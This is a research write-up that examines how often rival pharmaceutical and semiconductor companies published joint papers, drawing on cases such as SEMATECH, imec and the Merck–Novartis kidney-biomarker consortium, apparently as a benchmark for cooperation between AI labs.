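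*Links in science* (Calero Medina, 2012) includes the same three types in a wider study of scientific networks. Calero Medina also describes a method that combines a map of research topics with a record of who publishes with whom to find groups that work on the same subjects but have no papers together. She used it to look for potential research partners. The same method could identify drug companies that compete closely but never publish together, which a total for the whole industry cannot show.

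### Counts after 2009

There appears to be no published count of joint papers between rival drug companies for the years after 2009. More recent studies have collected data that would allow such a count, but used it to answer other questions.

*The importance of geographical distance to different types of R&D collaboration* examines 24,561 papers from Scopus that Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Takeda published with outside partners from 2000 to 2012. The companies worked less with partners who were further away, and distance mattered more in basic science than in clinical research. This gives some reason to expect more joint papers between rivals whose laboratories are close together, although the study did not test rivals separately.

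It is hard to calculate from these data what share of the companies' papers were written with rivals. Every paper in the set has an outside partner, so the total number of papers the companies published is missing. The study also classifies partners only by type of organisation, as Shermatov and colleagues did for medical devices. Searching the papers for each of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies would at least give the number of papers each pair published together in the selected areas of medicine.

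The same study mentions ViiV Healthcare, a joint venture that Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline set up to develop HIV drugs. Any newer count of joint papers would need a rule for ViiV's papers. If a paper's scientists list only ViiV as their employer, the count would miss it because it names one company, even though two rivals own that company. But if ViiV counts as a separate company, a paper it writes with GlaxoSmithKline looks like cooperation between two firms when one partly owns the other. Neither treatment is quite right, so an analyst should report such papers separately.

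Camerani and colleagues cover later years, 2011 to 2015, but their figure for academic co-authors doesn't measure how often rivals published together. They did link 570,000 subsidiaries to the companies in their sample, which is the slow part of such a count. Someone could use their list to count joint papers between rival drug companies for those years, after deciding which of the companies compete.

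The best available figures for drugs end in 2009, before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. They also combine 15 years into a single total, so we can't tell whether the share of papers written jointly by rivals was rising or falling at the end. The share of papers with any outside partner grew by about 15% between 1998 and 2009. If the rival share had grown by the same proportion over the next decade, an upper limit of 3.2% would have become 3.7%. A 1% error in the number of records would change the limit by more than that.

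## How often did rival chip companies publish together?

No published study appears to give the share of chip companies' papers that rivals wrote together. The data for such a figure exist, because chip researchers present much of their work at a few large conferences and the papers list their employers. But studies using these data have examined countries, universities and networks of individual researchers. Rival chip makers also did much of their joint research through outside organisations, so even a careful count of their joint papers could miss much of it.

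### What 28 years of conference papers allow

The largest collection of papers is in *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), by the European think tank Interface. It covers 17,518 papers from 1995 to 2022. Of these, 6,299 came from the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), 6,036 from the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) and 5,183 from the VLSI symposia, which cover chip manufacturing and circuit design. Interface treats these as the three leading conferences, but acknowledges that there are many others and that most research does not appear as conference papers.

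The share of papers from two or more institutions rose clearly between 1995 and 2010 and then levelled off. Joint papers by companies and academic institutions made up 15% of the total in 2000. Their share kept rising until 2012 and has fallen since. Company papers peaked in 2003, and since about 2010 academic institutions have contributed to more papers than companies have. Interface suggests that companies now write with academics less often partly because they write fewer papers, but it does not know why companies lost interest in presenting their research.

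These figures give only a very loose upper limit on how often companies wrote with other companies, not the rate itself. A joint paper between rivals has at least two institutions on it, so the rival share cannot be higher than the share of papers from two or more institutions. Interface plots that share on a chart but doesn't state it in the text. It must have been at least 15% in 2000, because it includes every paper by a company and a university. The upper limit on the rival share for that year is therefore 15% or more, compared with about 3% for the drug companies.

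Subtracting the 15% would not help, because it would remove any paper that two rivals wrote with a university, along with the irrelevant papers by one company and one university.

The denominators also differ. Interface's percentages are shares of all papers, including those with no company author, whereas the drug figure is a share of company papers only. If companies had been on two-thirds of the conference papers in 2000, the limit of 15% of all papers would equal 22.5% of company papers, which is too high to rule out any plausible rate.

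The fall in company papers is a reason to expect fewer joint papers between rivals after 2003. The three conferences have together accepted about 657 papers a year since 2004, with little variation. If two companies each present half as many papers while the total stays the same, the number of joint papers expected by chance falls to a quarter, and the expected share of each company's papers written with the other falls by half. A drop in joint papers over this period would therefore not show that chip companies had become less willing to work together.

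Someone could use Interface's data to make the missing count of rivals' joint papers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had 37 papers at the three conferences in 2022. In an average year of 657 papers, two rivals with 37 each would have about two joint papers by chance. One year would therefore be too short to judge a pair, but over ten years the expected count would be about 21. It would be harder to decide which of the 308 companies that Interface lists as the main company contributors are rivals, since some of them probably supply or buy from the others.

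*A morphology of Japanese and European corporate research networks* (Hicks, Isard and Martin, 1996) is an older source, with a wider subject than rivalry between chip companies. Any count of company partners taken from it would also have to be sorted into rivals, suppliers and customers before it could be compared with the drug figure.

### Who wrote with whom on one technology

Two Japanese studies address the question more directly by following a single technology. A transistor has a very thin insulating layer under its gate, the part that switches the current on and off. Chip makers made this layer from silicon dioxide for more than 40 years. In the early 2000s the layer became so thin that current leaked through it even when the transistor was off. The replacement combined a different insulator, called a high-k material, with a metal gate. Intel was the first to mass-produce processors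 with it, in 2007.

To find out why Japanese chip makers had fallen behind, Hiroyuki Chuma (中馬, 2010) collected papers on this technology and mapped 17,861 researchers linked directly or indirectly by co-authorship. *サイエンス型産業における国際競争力低下要因を探る* found that the Japanese companies' researchers were prominent as individuals but wrote mostly with one another.

Unlike some other Intel researchers, the engineers who developed the company's manufacturing process wrote almost entirely among themselves. In 2007, with the new gates already in production, they presented a paper at IEDM with 54 authors, all from Intel. A 2002 paper on an earlier advance had 43 authors, also all from Intel. Most papers at that conference had ten authors or fewer.

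A few Intel researchers published widely with outsiders. Wilman Tsai worked at imec, a chip research institute in Belgium, from about 2000, and Prasant Majhi worked at SEMATECH, an American research consortium. Chuma counted their co-authors and their co-authors' co-authors, and found 5,582 people across the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The same count for two leading IBM researchers was 5,213.

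These numbers can reflect indirect connections rather than joint papers between rivals. If Tsai wrote a paper with an imec scientist, and that scientist wrote a different one with a Panasonic engineer, Intel and Panasonic would be two steps apart on the map even if they had never published together. Panasonic sent several researchers to imec, which made such connections easy to form.

The method can also hide joint papers. Chuma used an algorithm to group researchers by who wrote with whom, then named each group after the company or consortium it seemed to represent. The algorithm put Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu in the same group as two Japanese research consortia, Selete and MIRAI. This could mean that researchers at the three companies often wrote together, or that they wrote with people at the consortia but not with each other. The more two rivals publish together, the more likely such an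 algorithm is to put them in the same group, so it is a poor tool for counting their joint papers.

Chuma's follow-up (中馬, 2011), *半導体産業における国際競争力低下要因を探る*, added patents. It covers 9,684 papers and 11,957 American patents from 1980 to 2010. Chuma included both because some companies mainly publish and others mainly patent, and because leading American chip makers rarely share patents with a consortium. Looking only at patents would therefore miss much of their consortium work.

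Several links on this larger map turned out, when checked, not to be real cooperation. Intel's apparent connection with Infineon, a German chip maker, came from one researcher who had changed jobs. Most of IBM's apparently close ties to the National University of Singapore came from confusing people with similar names. In one case, the data had merged IBM's Haining Yang with an H. S. Yang at Peking University, who had written with a professor in Singapore. Chuma had tried to prevent such errors by linking only people who had at least three papers or patents together. The counts for rivals are so small that a few such errors could easily account for most of the result.

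The best-connected researchers on the 2011 map were concentrated at SEMATECH and imec, so these two organisations, which sold no chips, were the main meeting places for the industry's researchers. IBM also had many of the best-connected researchers, but Intel had only two in the top hundred, Majhi and Tsai.

### SEMATECH

A research consortium is an organisation in which several firms, often rivals, fund and carry out research together. SEMATECH was probably the best known in the chip industry. Flamm and Wang describe in *SEMATECH Revisited* how 14 American chip makers formed it in 1987 and 1988, when the industry feared it was losing to Japan. Its planned budget was $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid half. Congress had partly exempted registered research consortia from antitrust law in 1984. SEMATECH admitted only American companies and turned away Japan's NEC in 1988,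 even though NEC had a factory in the United States.

SEMATECH's members argued at first about what it should do. Over time it focused more on the equipment and materials that chip makers buy from suppliers. Rivals could cooperate on these more easily because they bought from many of the same suppliers and all gained if the machines improved. The suppliers formed their own organisation to work with SEMATECH and received a seat on its board. Under a new plan in 1992, SEMATECH also aimed to shorten the time between generations of chip technology and to make better use of computer simulation to design manufacturing processes.

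Flamm and Wang give a simple account of why rivals might want to share some projects and not others. Suppose two companies must each complete the same preliminary work before starting a project of their own. In this invented example, the preliminary work costs $60 million, each company's own project costs $40 million, and the result brings in $115 million. A company working alone earns a 15% return, so it will not start if it requires 20%. If the two companies split the preliminary work, each spends $70 million instead of $100 million, and the return rises to 64%. Both now go ahead, and they still compete on the final projects.

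SEMATECH's members similarly committed money to shared projects while competing on their internal research, under arrangements meant to limit leaks. They could do this without writing papers together. There were 91 possible pairs among the 14 companies, but each company needed a relationship only with SEMATECH to take part.

SEMATECH's staffing could also hide joint work, because companies sent their own researchers there on assignment. In *VLSI SYMPOSIUM Report*, Borland interviewed Byoung Hun Lee, who managed the consortium's programme on advanced gates while on assignment from IBM. If an IBM researcher and an Intel researcher at SEMATECH wrote a paper together, a search by company would count it as a joint paper between rivals only if both listed their employers. If they gave only SEMATECH as their affiliation, the search would miss it.

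Economists have disagreed about how much SEMATECH's members gained from the shared research. In a study discussed by Flamm and Wang, Irwin and Klenow compared chip makers' research spending from 1971 to 1993 and found that SEMATECH members spent slightly less relative to sales, though the difference was only marginally significant. They concluded that SEMATECH mainly saved its members from duplicating each other's work. If a shared dollar replaced a dollar of internal research at each of 14 companies, total spending would fall by $13 for every dollar that SEMATECH spent, with no loss of results.

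Flamm and Wang object that this assumes shared projects are perfect substitutes for internal ones. In the example with the preliminary work, sharing makes both companies start projects they would otherwise have rejected, so their spending could go up. They argue that a change in total spending therefore can't show what kind of research SEMATECH did. After federal funding ended by mutual agreement in 1996, the member companies paid more than they had before, which is some evidence that they found SEMATECH useful. However, three members had left in 1992, so the benefits were not obvious to everyone.

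In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign companies on the move to larger, 300 mm silicon wafers. It set up International SEMATECH in 1998 for the growing number of projects with foreign members and merged into it the following year. By the time Flamm and Wang wrote, the new organisation had eight American and five foreign members. A count limited to American chip makers would miss any papers from these later partnerships.

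### imec

Rivals could also work separately with the same research institute. The best example is imec, which began in Leuven as a Belgian centre for microelectronics and now works with chip companies from around the world. It had almost no papers at Interface's three conferences in 1995, about 20 in 2005, 40 in 2010 and 41 in 2022. In 2019 it contributed to 48 papers, compared with 26 from all the chip companies in the European Union.

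TSMC's output rose similarly, from almost no papers in 1995 to 37 in 2022. The company has done research with imec since at least 2005, and the two work closely on new manufacturing processes. Imec does not sell chips, so it is not a rival of TSMC, and their joint papers do not belong in the count. Interface classes imec as academic and would record such a paper as cooperation between academia and industry.

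If imec wrote ten papers with each of five competing chip makers, and no paper included more than one of them, there would be 50 joint papers but none between rivals. The five companies might still have learned a great deal from the same experiments, because imec's scientists would have worked on all of them.

Some of the cooperation may be missing even from a count of papers that companies wrote with imec. Silicon Semiconductor's *IMEC has plenty for show and tell* announced 26 papers that imec's researchers were about to present at a conference on lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to the announcement, the papers covered progress by imec and its core partners. A count of joint papers would include a partner only if one of its employees was an author.

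Addresses on the papers suggest that foreign companies place researchers close to imec. Between 1995 and 2022, companies with an address in Belgium wrote 120 papers with European research institutes, or 55% of the papers from Belgian company addresses. Companies headquartered in Belgium wrote only two papers with these institutes. Interface thinks the likely reason is that imec attracts foreign companies.

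Even so, less than 5% of the conference papers from American, South Korean and Taiwanese chip companies had a co-author at a European research institute. These companies may have learned more from imec than that share suggests.

### Joint development alliances

Chip makers have sometimes developed a manufacturing process together without a separate institute. Joint papers seem more likely in these cases, since there may be no third organisation to publish on the companies' behalf. One example is the Crolles2 Alliance, which ran from 2002 to 2007 between STMicroelectronics, Philips and Motorola, whose chip business became Freescale. Chuma describes it as an international consortium backed by the French government and concerned mainly with development.

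Nobody seems to have published a count of the alliance's papers, or of how many listed more than one of the three companies. The count could greatly affect an estimate of how often rival chip companies publish together. A five-year alliance can produce a series of papers, so an analyst who happened to choose these three companies could get a high rate from that one project.

The partners also changed after the alliance ended in 2007, as Freescale and STMicroelectronics both joined a group of companies around IBM. Any papers the two later wrote together might also list IBM, so a yearly count could show one set of joint papers replacing another. To interpret that change, an analyst would need to know which companies belonged to each alliance in each year, and who owned whom.

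## Which stages of research did rivals publish on together?

The clearest examples of rival drug companies publishing together come from safety testing, which falls between discovering a compound and trying it in patients. The chip examples seem to come from the years between basic research and production. Nobody seems to have sorted rivals' joint papers by stage in either industry, so the evidence comes from individual projects and from studies of company partners in general.

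### From discovery to clinical trials

A new drug begins in discovery, where chemists and biologists look for a molecule that acts on a disease. In the next step, toxicology, the company gives promising compounds to animals to see what harm they do and at what dose. Regulators expect results from two mammal species, one of them a rodent, before the first person takes the drug. Compounds that pass go into clinical trials.

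According to Rafols and colleagues, drug companies write discovery papers mainly to stay connected to academic science, and development papers mainly for regulators, doctors and those who pay for medicines.

Drug companies have reasons to keep rivals off their papers in both discovery and clinical trials. During discovery, a rival could take the idea, because the compound may not have a patent yet. By the time of clinical trials, a patent usually removes most of that risk, but the paper helps sell the drug, and the rival may be selling a competing one. Companies have less reason to keep rivals off papers about safety-testing methods, because a better test for liver damage works on any company's compound.

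The mix of stages also changed between 1995 and 2009, as the large companies published less in their traditional fields of chemistry and biomedicine and more in clinical fields, health services and computational biology. In brain research they moved from neuroscience towards psychiatry and clinical neurology. They also depended more on partners in the fields where they were expanding. A company scientist was corresponding author on 44% of jointly written papers in those fields in 1998 and 36% in 2009, while in the shrinking fields the share fell only from 52% to 49%. If rivals publish together more at some stages than at others, a shift like this could affect the rival joint-paper share even if no company's willingness to cooperate changed.

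### What drug companies publish alone

*Open innovation* (Fonke, 2021), a master's thesis from Hasselt University in Belgium, compares the papers that drug companies write alone with those they write with others. It covers 59,023 papers that 62 drug companies published between 1994 and 2002. Fonke classified a paper as independent if every address on it belonged to the company or its subsidiaries, which was true of 7,399 papers (12.5%). He classified the rest as collaborative, whether the partner was a university, a supplier or a rival.

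Fonke judged how basic each paper was by its journal, on a four-step scale from applied to basic. The independent papers were slightly more basic on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Fonke had expected the opposite, since universities do most basic research and are companies' main partners. One explanation in the thesis is that companies do basic research alone on narrow questions close to their own products, because they can't interest a partner or want to keep control of the results.

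A simpler explanation may be that companies need hospitals to recruit patients for clinical trials. Their papers on trials therefore probably have outside authors more often than their laboratory papers do, and trial papers appear in applied journals.

The data also seem to undercount independent papers after 1997. At least 80% of the independent papers date from 1994 to 1997, although the full set does not lean towards those years in the same way. If the papers were spread evenly over the nine years, fewer than 5% of those from 1998 to 2002 would be independent. The figures from Rafols and colleagues imply that 38% of the largest companies' papers had no outside partner in 1998, and 32% in 2002. The two studies cover different companies, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Fonke's rule treats any address that doesn't match the company or its subsidiaries as a partner, so an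 in-house paper is counted as collaborative if it lists a subsidiary that the rule doesn't recognise.

The dates also matter for the main result. Company papers were becoming more clinical over time, so the independent papers may look more basic partly because they are older.

Fonke's patent data don't suggest that companies keep their most valuable work to themselves. If they did, a company's own patents should make up a larger share of the patents citing its independent papers than of those citing its collaborative papers. The share was slightly lower for independent papers, averaging 4.4% compared with 5.4%, though the difference is only weakly significant.

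None of this evidence separates rivals from other partners. At most a few percent of the largest companies' papers had a co-author from a rival, so rivals could behave quite differently from other partners without affecting Fonke's averages.

### The kidney tests

Drug-safety research is the closest parallel to AI safety research. In both, companies look for harm that their products might do, and rivals can use the same methods on their own products. The best-documented case of rivals working together on drug safety is their work on a set of tests for kidney damage.

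The usual blood tests for kidney damage measure creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that healthy kidneys remove, but these tests often miss early damage. Merck and Novartis each looked for proteins in urine that would reveal it sooner. They then shared their findings with the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which included scientists from 16 drug companies, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The nonprofit Critical Path Institute had set up the consortium. Technology Networks described the project as the first in which drug companies jointly proposed new safety tests to regulators.

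The companies had a lot to gain from better tests. At least a third of the compounds that enter development fail because they damage organs, according to a press release from Nature Biotechnology, which published the consortium's papers.

In *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity*, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) report that the consortium considered 22 markers and submitted seven (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009). The data came from rats at three sites.

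| | Merck | Novartis | FDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compounds that damage kidneys | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Comparison compounds that do not | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| New markers measured | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor 3 | KIM-1, clusterin, total protein, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin | KIM-1 |

Only KIM-1, a protein that kidney cells produce after injury, appears in all three columns. The rat data for each of the other six markers came from a single company. The three sites had only two damaging compounds in common, the cancer drug cisplatin and the antibiotic gentamicin. Merck and Novartis had therefore presented two largely separate research programmes together, with enough overlap to check one marker.

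The two companies had to agree on how to describe kidney injury, so their pathologists adopted a common vocabulary and graded damage from 0 to 5, although they disagreed about some minor lesions that also occur in untreated rats. They treated these grades as the correct answer when judging each marker.

The measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen injured rat has a higher reading than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect marker scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. At Merck, KIM-1 and albumin beat both blood tests. At Novartis, KIM-1 and clusterin beat both at detecting damage to the kidney's tubules, while cystatin C and β2-microglobulin did so for damage to its filters. Total protein beat only creatinine. Trefoil factor 3 did not outperform the blood tests but added information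 to them.

The FDA accepted all seven markers in April 2008, for voluntary use in rats alongside the existing tests. Blank and colleagues wanted more evidence before anyone relied on the markers to monitor kidney damage in people. They were also concerned that some pathologists had not been blinded and so could have known which rats had received which treatment. The FDA's laboratory had supplied some of the data, so the agency was partly reviewing its own work.

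#### What the companies kept back

Merck did not name one of its compounds, which appears in the review only as "carbapenem A", after the family of antibiotics it belongs to. The companies gave the FDA spreadsheets with results for individual animals, and the agency stored them under restricted access.

Most of the kidney-damaging compounds named in the review are well-known poisons or old drugs, such as mercuric chloride and gentamicin. By testing these, the companies could share a great deal about the method used in an experiment while revealing almost nothing about the products they planned to sell.

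The companies still shared more than the industry usually does. Most regulators treat the data companies file as commercially confidential, according to RAPS's *The Case for Sharing Private Drug and Device Data*. If Merck had filed its kidney results alone, Novartis would not normally have seen them.

#### Who signed the papers

The consortium's work on the seven markers appeared in ten papers in a special issue in May 2010, according to the Flinn Foundation's *C-Path's PSTC announces special issue of Nature Biotechnology* (2010). One paper has authors from a Harvard teaching hospital, Merck and Novartis. Another, on the dealings with the regulators, has contributors from 13 large drug companies. These are all of the 15 companies that Rafols and colleagues studied except Bayer and Novo Nordisk.

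In a count of company pairs, the second paper would add 78, although only two of its 13 companies supplied the rat data. The other 11 may have contributed advice, criticism or support, which can matter a great deal to a regulator.

The papers also came out years after the research. The consortium made its first submission in June 2007, almost three years before the special issue, and the research was done before that. A count of joint papers from 1995 to 2009 would leave out the whole project, even though the companies did the work in those years.

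By September 2011 the consortium had 18 corporate members and six working groups, covering the kidney, liver, muscle, blood vessels, heart enlargement and cancer, according to Clinical Leader (2011). The FDA later approved a combined measure of kidney injury for use in clinical trials, the first safety marker it had formally accepted for that purpose. The evidence came from the consortium and a second group, according to the Critical Path Institute's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*. These tests were on people, so joint safety work had moved from the animal stage into clinical trials.

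#### Pooling results on the companies' own compounds

Other projects involved data closer to the companies' products. In eTOX, a European project, drug companies pooled the results of old animal toxicity studies so that researchers could learn to predict harm from a compound's structure. *An analysis of the attrition of drug candidates from four major pharmaceutical companies* (Waring et al., 2015) combined records from AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer to study why candidates fail. Earlier studies had been inconclusive because each company had too few compounds. The larger set showed a link between a compound's physical and chemical properties and its failure in clinical trials for safety reasons.

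These records are more sensitive than results on mercuric chloride, because a rival that learns which compounds failed can avoid repeating an expensive mistake. But a company loses no sales by disclosing problems with a drug it has abandoned, and it learns about three other companies' failures in return.

The comparison with AI labs is weakest on the role of the regulator. A kidney test is of little use to a drug company unless the FDA accepts the results, and the FDA wants evidence from more than one laboratory. That gave Merck a reason to work with Novartis. An AI lab that invents a test for dangerous behaviour doesn't have that reason, because it can use the test the same day without anyone's approval.

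### Early and late stages in chip making

Each chip manufacturing technology goes through its own stages, though none is equivalent to a clinical trial. Kapoor and McGrath (2014), in *Unmasking the interplay between technology evolution and R&D collaboration*, used more than 12,000 conference papers from 1990 to 2010 to follow deep ultraviolet lithography, which uses short-wavelength light.

They divided the technology's history into emergence, growth and maturity, and compared suppliers (which make the equipment and materials), users (which make the chips) and research organisations. They argued that each stage brings different problems, so companies should change how much they collaborate and with whom. The papers did show that the three groups changed how they worked together as the technology matured.

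Two rival chip makers are both users, so a change in the number of papers that users write with suppliers or research institutes doesn't show whether rivals were publishing together more. Measuring that would require a separate count of papers by two or more users at each stage.

In early work on the same technology, the equipment maker ASM Lithography and imec started a project on 193-nanometre light and invited chip makers to join, according to Photonics Media's *Firms Look for Partners in Deep-Ultraviolet Lithography Research*. The two argued that working together would cost less than working separately. As with imec's other projects, chip makers that joined could have worked alongside rivals without publishing with them.

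Joint papers at each stage are better measured as a share of all papers than as a count, because the number of papers on a technology also changes as it matures. *Evolution in the concentration of activities in lithography* (2016) gives the example of methods for printing finer detail with existing light sources. One or two papers on them appeared at a leading conference in 1989 and 1990, and 35 by 1994. Papers on such methods later become rarer because the methods become common knowledge. If rivals jointly wrote 5% of the papers at every stage, we would expect 0.1 joint papers out of two and 1.75 out of 35. A count would make joint papers seem to begin in the growth stage, even though nothing about the rivals had changed.

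The history of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the successor to deep ultraviolet, suggests that chip companies found it useful to pool their work when the basic idea was no longer new but nobody could yet sell a product made with it. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, dates fundamental research to 1981–1992, applied research to 1993–1997, work in consortia to 1997–2009 and commercial development to 2010 onwards, so consortia took over only after 16 years of research.

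SEMATECH also did most of its work fairly close to production. A research grant abstract published by Grantome describes SEMATECH's main focus as projects of one to three years that helped equipment suppliers, and calls it an early failure at long-term research among competitors. Silicon Semiconductor reported that members of such groups commonly disagree about how far ahead of manufacturing to work, with some wanting ten years and others 18 to 24 months.

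Rivals in these cases published together on applied research, including the kidney tests, so the cases don't support the idea that rivals cooperate most on basic science and less as research gets closer to a product. Basic research may be less attractive to share because nobody knows yet who will benefit, whereas rivals who all need the same machine or safety test can see what they will get.

### Is pre-competitive research defined by the sharing?

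People usually explain such projects by calling them pre-competitive, meaning that the projects don't decide whose product wins. The term helps predict which papers rivals will write together only if someone can apply it before the rivals agree to share. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because research counts as pre-competitive only once rivals have shared it.

Some definitions have this problem. A summary of a discussion at the National Academies defines the "precompetitive space" as the stages of product development in which competitors collaborate and share information, which makes the claim true by definition. Several participants wanted a clearer definition, and one of the priorities they listed was to define the space so that companies could publish early results without endangering their intellectual property.

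Raymond Woosley, then head of the Critical Path Institute, came closer to a testable definition in *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (2010), which lists what drug companies can share, including data standards, methods for testing safety and efficacy, and knowledge of diseases. A reader can compare a paper with this list without knowing who wrote the paper. But Woosley published the list three years after the consortium first submitted its kidney data, so it may describe what companies had already agreed to share.

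Chip makers were one of the models for this approach. Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid (2010), in *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science*, cite them as having cooperated successfully on standards and applied science. But members of SEMATECH, the chip industry's research consortium, argued about what to work on before they settled on equipment and materials, so they found the boundary between shared and competitive research partly by trial and error.

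The kidney tests could have been called either competitive or pre-competitive research. Merck had studied trefoil factor 3 extensively in its own laboratories before the submission. A company with a better test for kidney damage could drop bad compounds sooner than its competitors and spend the money on good ones. If Merck had kept its markers secret, we would probably call them a competitive advantage.

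Even without the agreement, there was reason to expect companies to share safety markers. A company can use a secret marker to guide its own choices, but the marker can't help persuade a regulator that doesn't know about it. Someone who knew this in 2005 could have predicted that drug companies would cooperate on safety tests before they cooperated on methods for finding new compounds, for example. So the label was not entirely circular in this case, although it depended as much on how the FDA works as on the science.

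Other cases count against the claim. In the Crolles2 Alliance, three chip companies developed a manufacturing process together, and each could use it to make chips for sale. The process could also help them take sales from companies outside the alliance. IBM and Motorola went further and designed a processor together. If these partners published on their joint work, the papers would be hard to call pre-competitive, except in the sense that the partners had agreed not to compete on that part.

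A fair test would use joint papers chosen without regard to subject. The kidney papers are unsuitable because their authors belonged to a consortium whose purpose was to share safety methods. A better source would be the large drug companies' joint papers from 1995 to 2009, which probably number a few thousand. A random sample of 100 would estimate the pre-competitive share to within about ten percentage points.

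The people classifying the papers would need a rule that doesn't mention sharing. They could call a paper competitive if it reports results on a compound that one of the companies on it was selling or developing at the time, and pre-competitive otherwise. Two people could apply the rule separately with the company names hidden, then compare their answers. Methods papers and trials of a named drug would be easy to classify. Papers like a study of carbapenem A would be harder, because the method is open to everyone but the company has hidden the product's name.

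## Did joint papers go with real flows of knowledge between rivals?

It is still unclear how much joint papers between rivals reflect what the companies learned from each other. Merck and Novartis co-authored papers about kidney tests, but that doesn't show that either company later used the other's findings. Studies of the drug and chip industries have found that companies learn a good deal from competitors, and that drug companies whose scientists write papers with universities tend to do better research. The best-known of these studies did not compare rivals that had written a paper together with rivals that had not, though a narrower study may have.

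### What a direct test would need

A direct test is to compare how much a company uses its co-author's knowledge after a joint paper with how much similar companies without a joint paper use it. Because every competitor can read the published results, the company should have learned something that other readers did not, or learned it earlier.

The kidney tests would suit a small version of this. Only Novartis supplied results on the marker clusterin, so someone could check whether Merck's later toxicology studies measured clusterin sooner or more often than those of companies outside the consortium. Other consortium members would be a poor comparison because they may also have seen the data.

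For whole companies, researchers usually turn to patents. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so we can calculate how much of company A's patenting draws on company B:

$$c_{AB} = \frac{\text{citations in A's patents to B's patents}}{\text{all citations in A's patents}}$$

A rise in this rate after a joint paper could have many causes. B may simply have become more important to everyone. The test therefore subtracts the change for a similar company, C, that wrote nothing with B:

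$$\text{effect} = (c_{AB}^{\text{after}} - c_{AB}^{\text{before}}) - (c_{CB}^{\text{after}} - c_{CB}^{\text{before}})$$

In this invented example, the patents of A and C each contain 1,000 citations in each period.

| Company | Citations to B before | Citations to B after | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, which wrote a paper with B | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| C, which did not | 18 | 26 | 8 |

A's citations to B rose by 7 more than C's did. If the four counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% range is 7, give or take about 20, so the example is consistent with no effect. Ten such comparisons with the same result would total 70, give or take 62, which just excludes zero. Patent citations from a single pair of rivals are therefore rarely enough to detect the effect of a joint paper, even when the effect is real.

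The start of a joint project is a better dividing line between "before" and "after" than the publication date, although papers often don't give the start date. Merck and Novartis were sharing kidney data by 2007 at the latest, but the papers came out in 2010. If an analyst divided the periods at 2010, most of what the companies learned from each other would fall in the "before" period, and the test could miss it.

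Pairs that never wrote together, which are needed as a comparison group, may also be rare among large drug companies. The 15 companies that Rafols and colleagues studied may have averaged almost 50 joint papers per pair over 15 years. An analyst could instead compare the same two companies in different fields. If they wrote together on kidney damage but not on asthma, the analyst could check whether they began to cite each other more on kidney damage than on asthma. This also controls for anything that makes the two companies close in general, such as neighbouring laboratories.

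### Measuring what a company learned

Patent citations are easy to count but only a rough guide to what inventors knew. Lawyers and patent examiners add some of them, so an inventor may never have seen a patent that their own patent cites. Citations also miss knowledge that a company keeps secret, and knowledge that leads it not to start a project. When four drug companies pooled their records of failed compounds, the main benefit may have come from projects they decided not to start, which leave no patents.

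New products are closer to what companies care about, but they take years to appear. Cockburn and Henderson (2001), in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, put the average time from a company's discovery to a drug for patients at 12 to 14 years. Much else happens to a company in that time, so it is hard to credit a drug to one paper.

Surveys and interviews can reveal things that patents don't. For example, people told Lim what Motorola's engineers had worked out from IBM's design rules. But people forget where they picked up an idea, and they may not want to admit it came from a competitor.

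Some researchers use joint papers as the measure of knowledge flows without testing the link. Lim lists this among several shortcuts in large studies, along with assuming that companies with similar technology learn more from each other. A study that measures knowledge flows by counting joint papers can't also test whether the two go together.

Results also depend on whose work a study follows. At the five companies where Lim matched scientists to their patents (DuPont, Merck, IBM, Intel and AT&T), those who wrote a larger share of their papers with academic and government scientists had fewer patents. Lim suggests that these scientists are likely gatekeepers, who bring in outside knowledge that their colleagues then use. If so, following only the scientists who signed the joint papers could make it look as if the companies gained nothing from the papers, or even lost by them. The same could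 be true of scientists who write with a rival, so a test should follow the whole company or at least the whole research group.

### Rivals that publish together were often close already

The main problem with any such comparison is selection. Companies that write a paper together were probably close beforehand. They study the same diseases or materials, hire from the same universities and go to the same conferences, all of which could lead them to use each other's knowledge without a joint paper.

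Rivals may also be learning from the same third party. By 1972 Laragh and his collaborators had worked out the structure of one of the body's systems for regulating blood pressure. Cockburn and Henderson report that by 1975 several drug companies had used this research to design tests for new blood pressure drugs. Two of those companies could easily have had similar patents that cited each other. If they had also written a paper together, an analyst might conclude that one had learned from the other, when both had learned from Laragh's group.

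A paper can look joint because a scientist moved from one company to its rival. The scientist also takes knowledge to the rival, so joint papers and flows of knowledge appear together, even though the knowledge would have flowed without the paper.

How much selection matters depends on how the joint papers are used. To find out whether writing papers together makes rivals learn from each other, a study has to account for all these other causes. For a benchmark, joint papers only need to be a reliable sign of learning. If an alliance leads two companies both to share knowledge and to publish together, their joint papers are a good sign of the sharing even though the papers didn't cause it. But if two companies write together merely because they work in the same field, and learn no more from each other than other companies in that field do, their joint papers show only that their research overlaps.

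### Papers with universities

The strongest evidence on joint papers in the drug industry concerns those that companies wrote with universities and other publicly funded laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, Cockburn and Henderson (1998) measured how connected companies were to outside science by counting the papers their scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. Companies with more of these connections were significantly better at discovering drugs.

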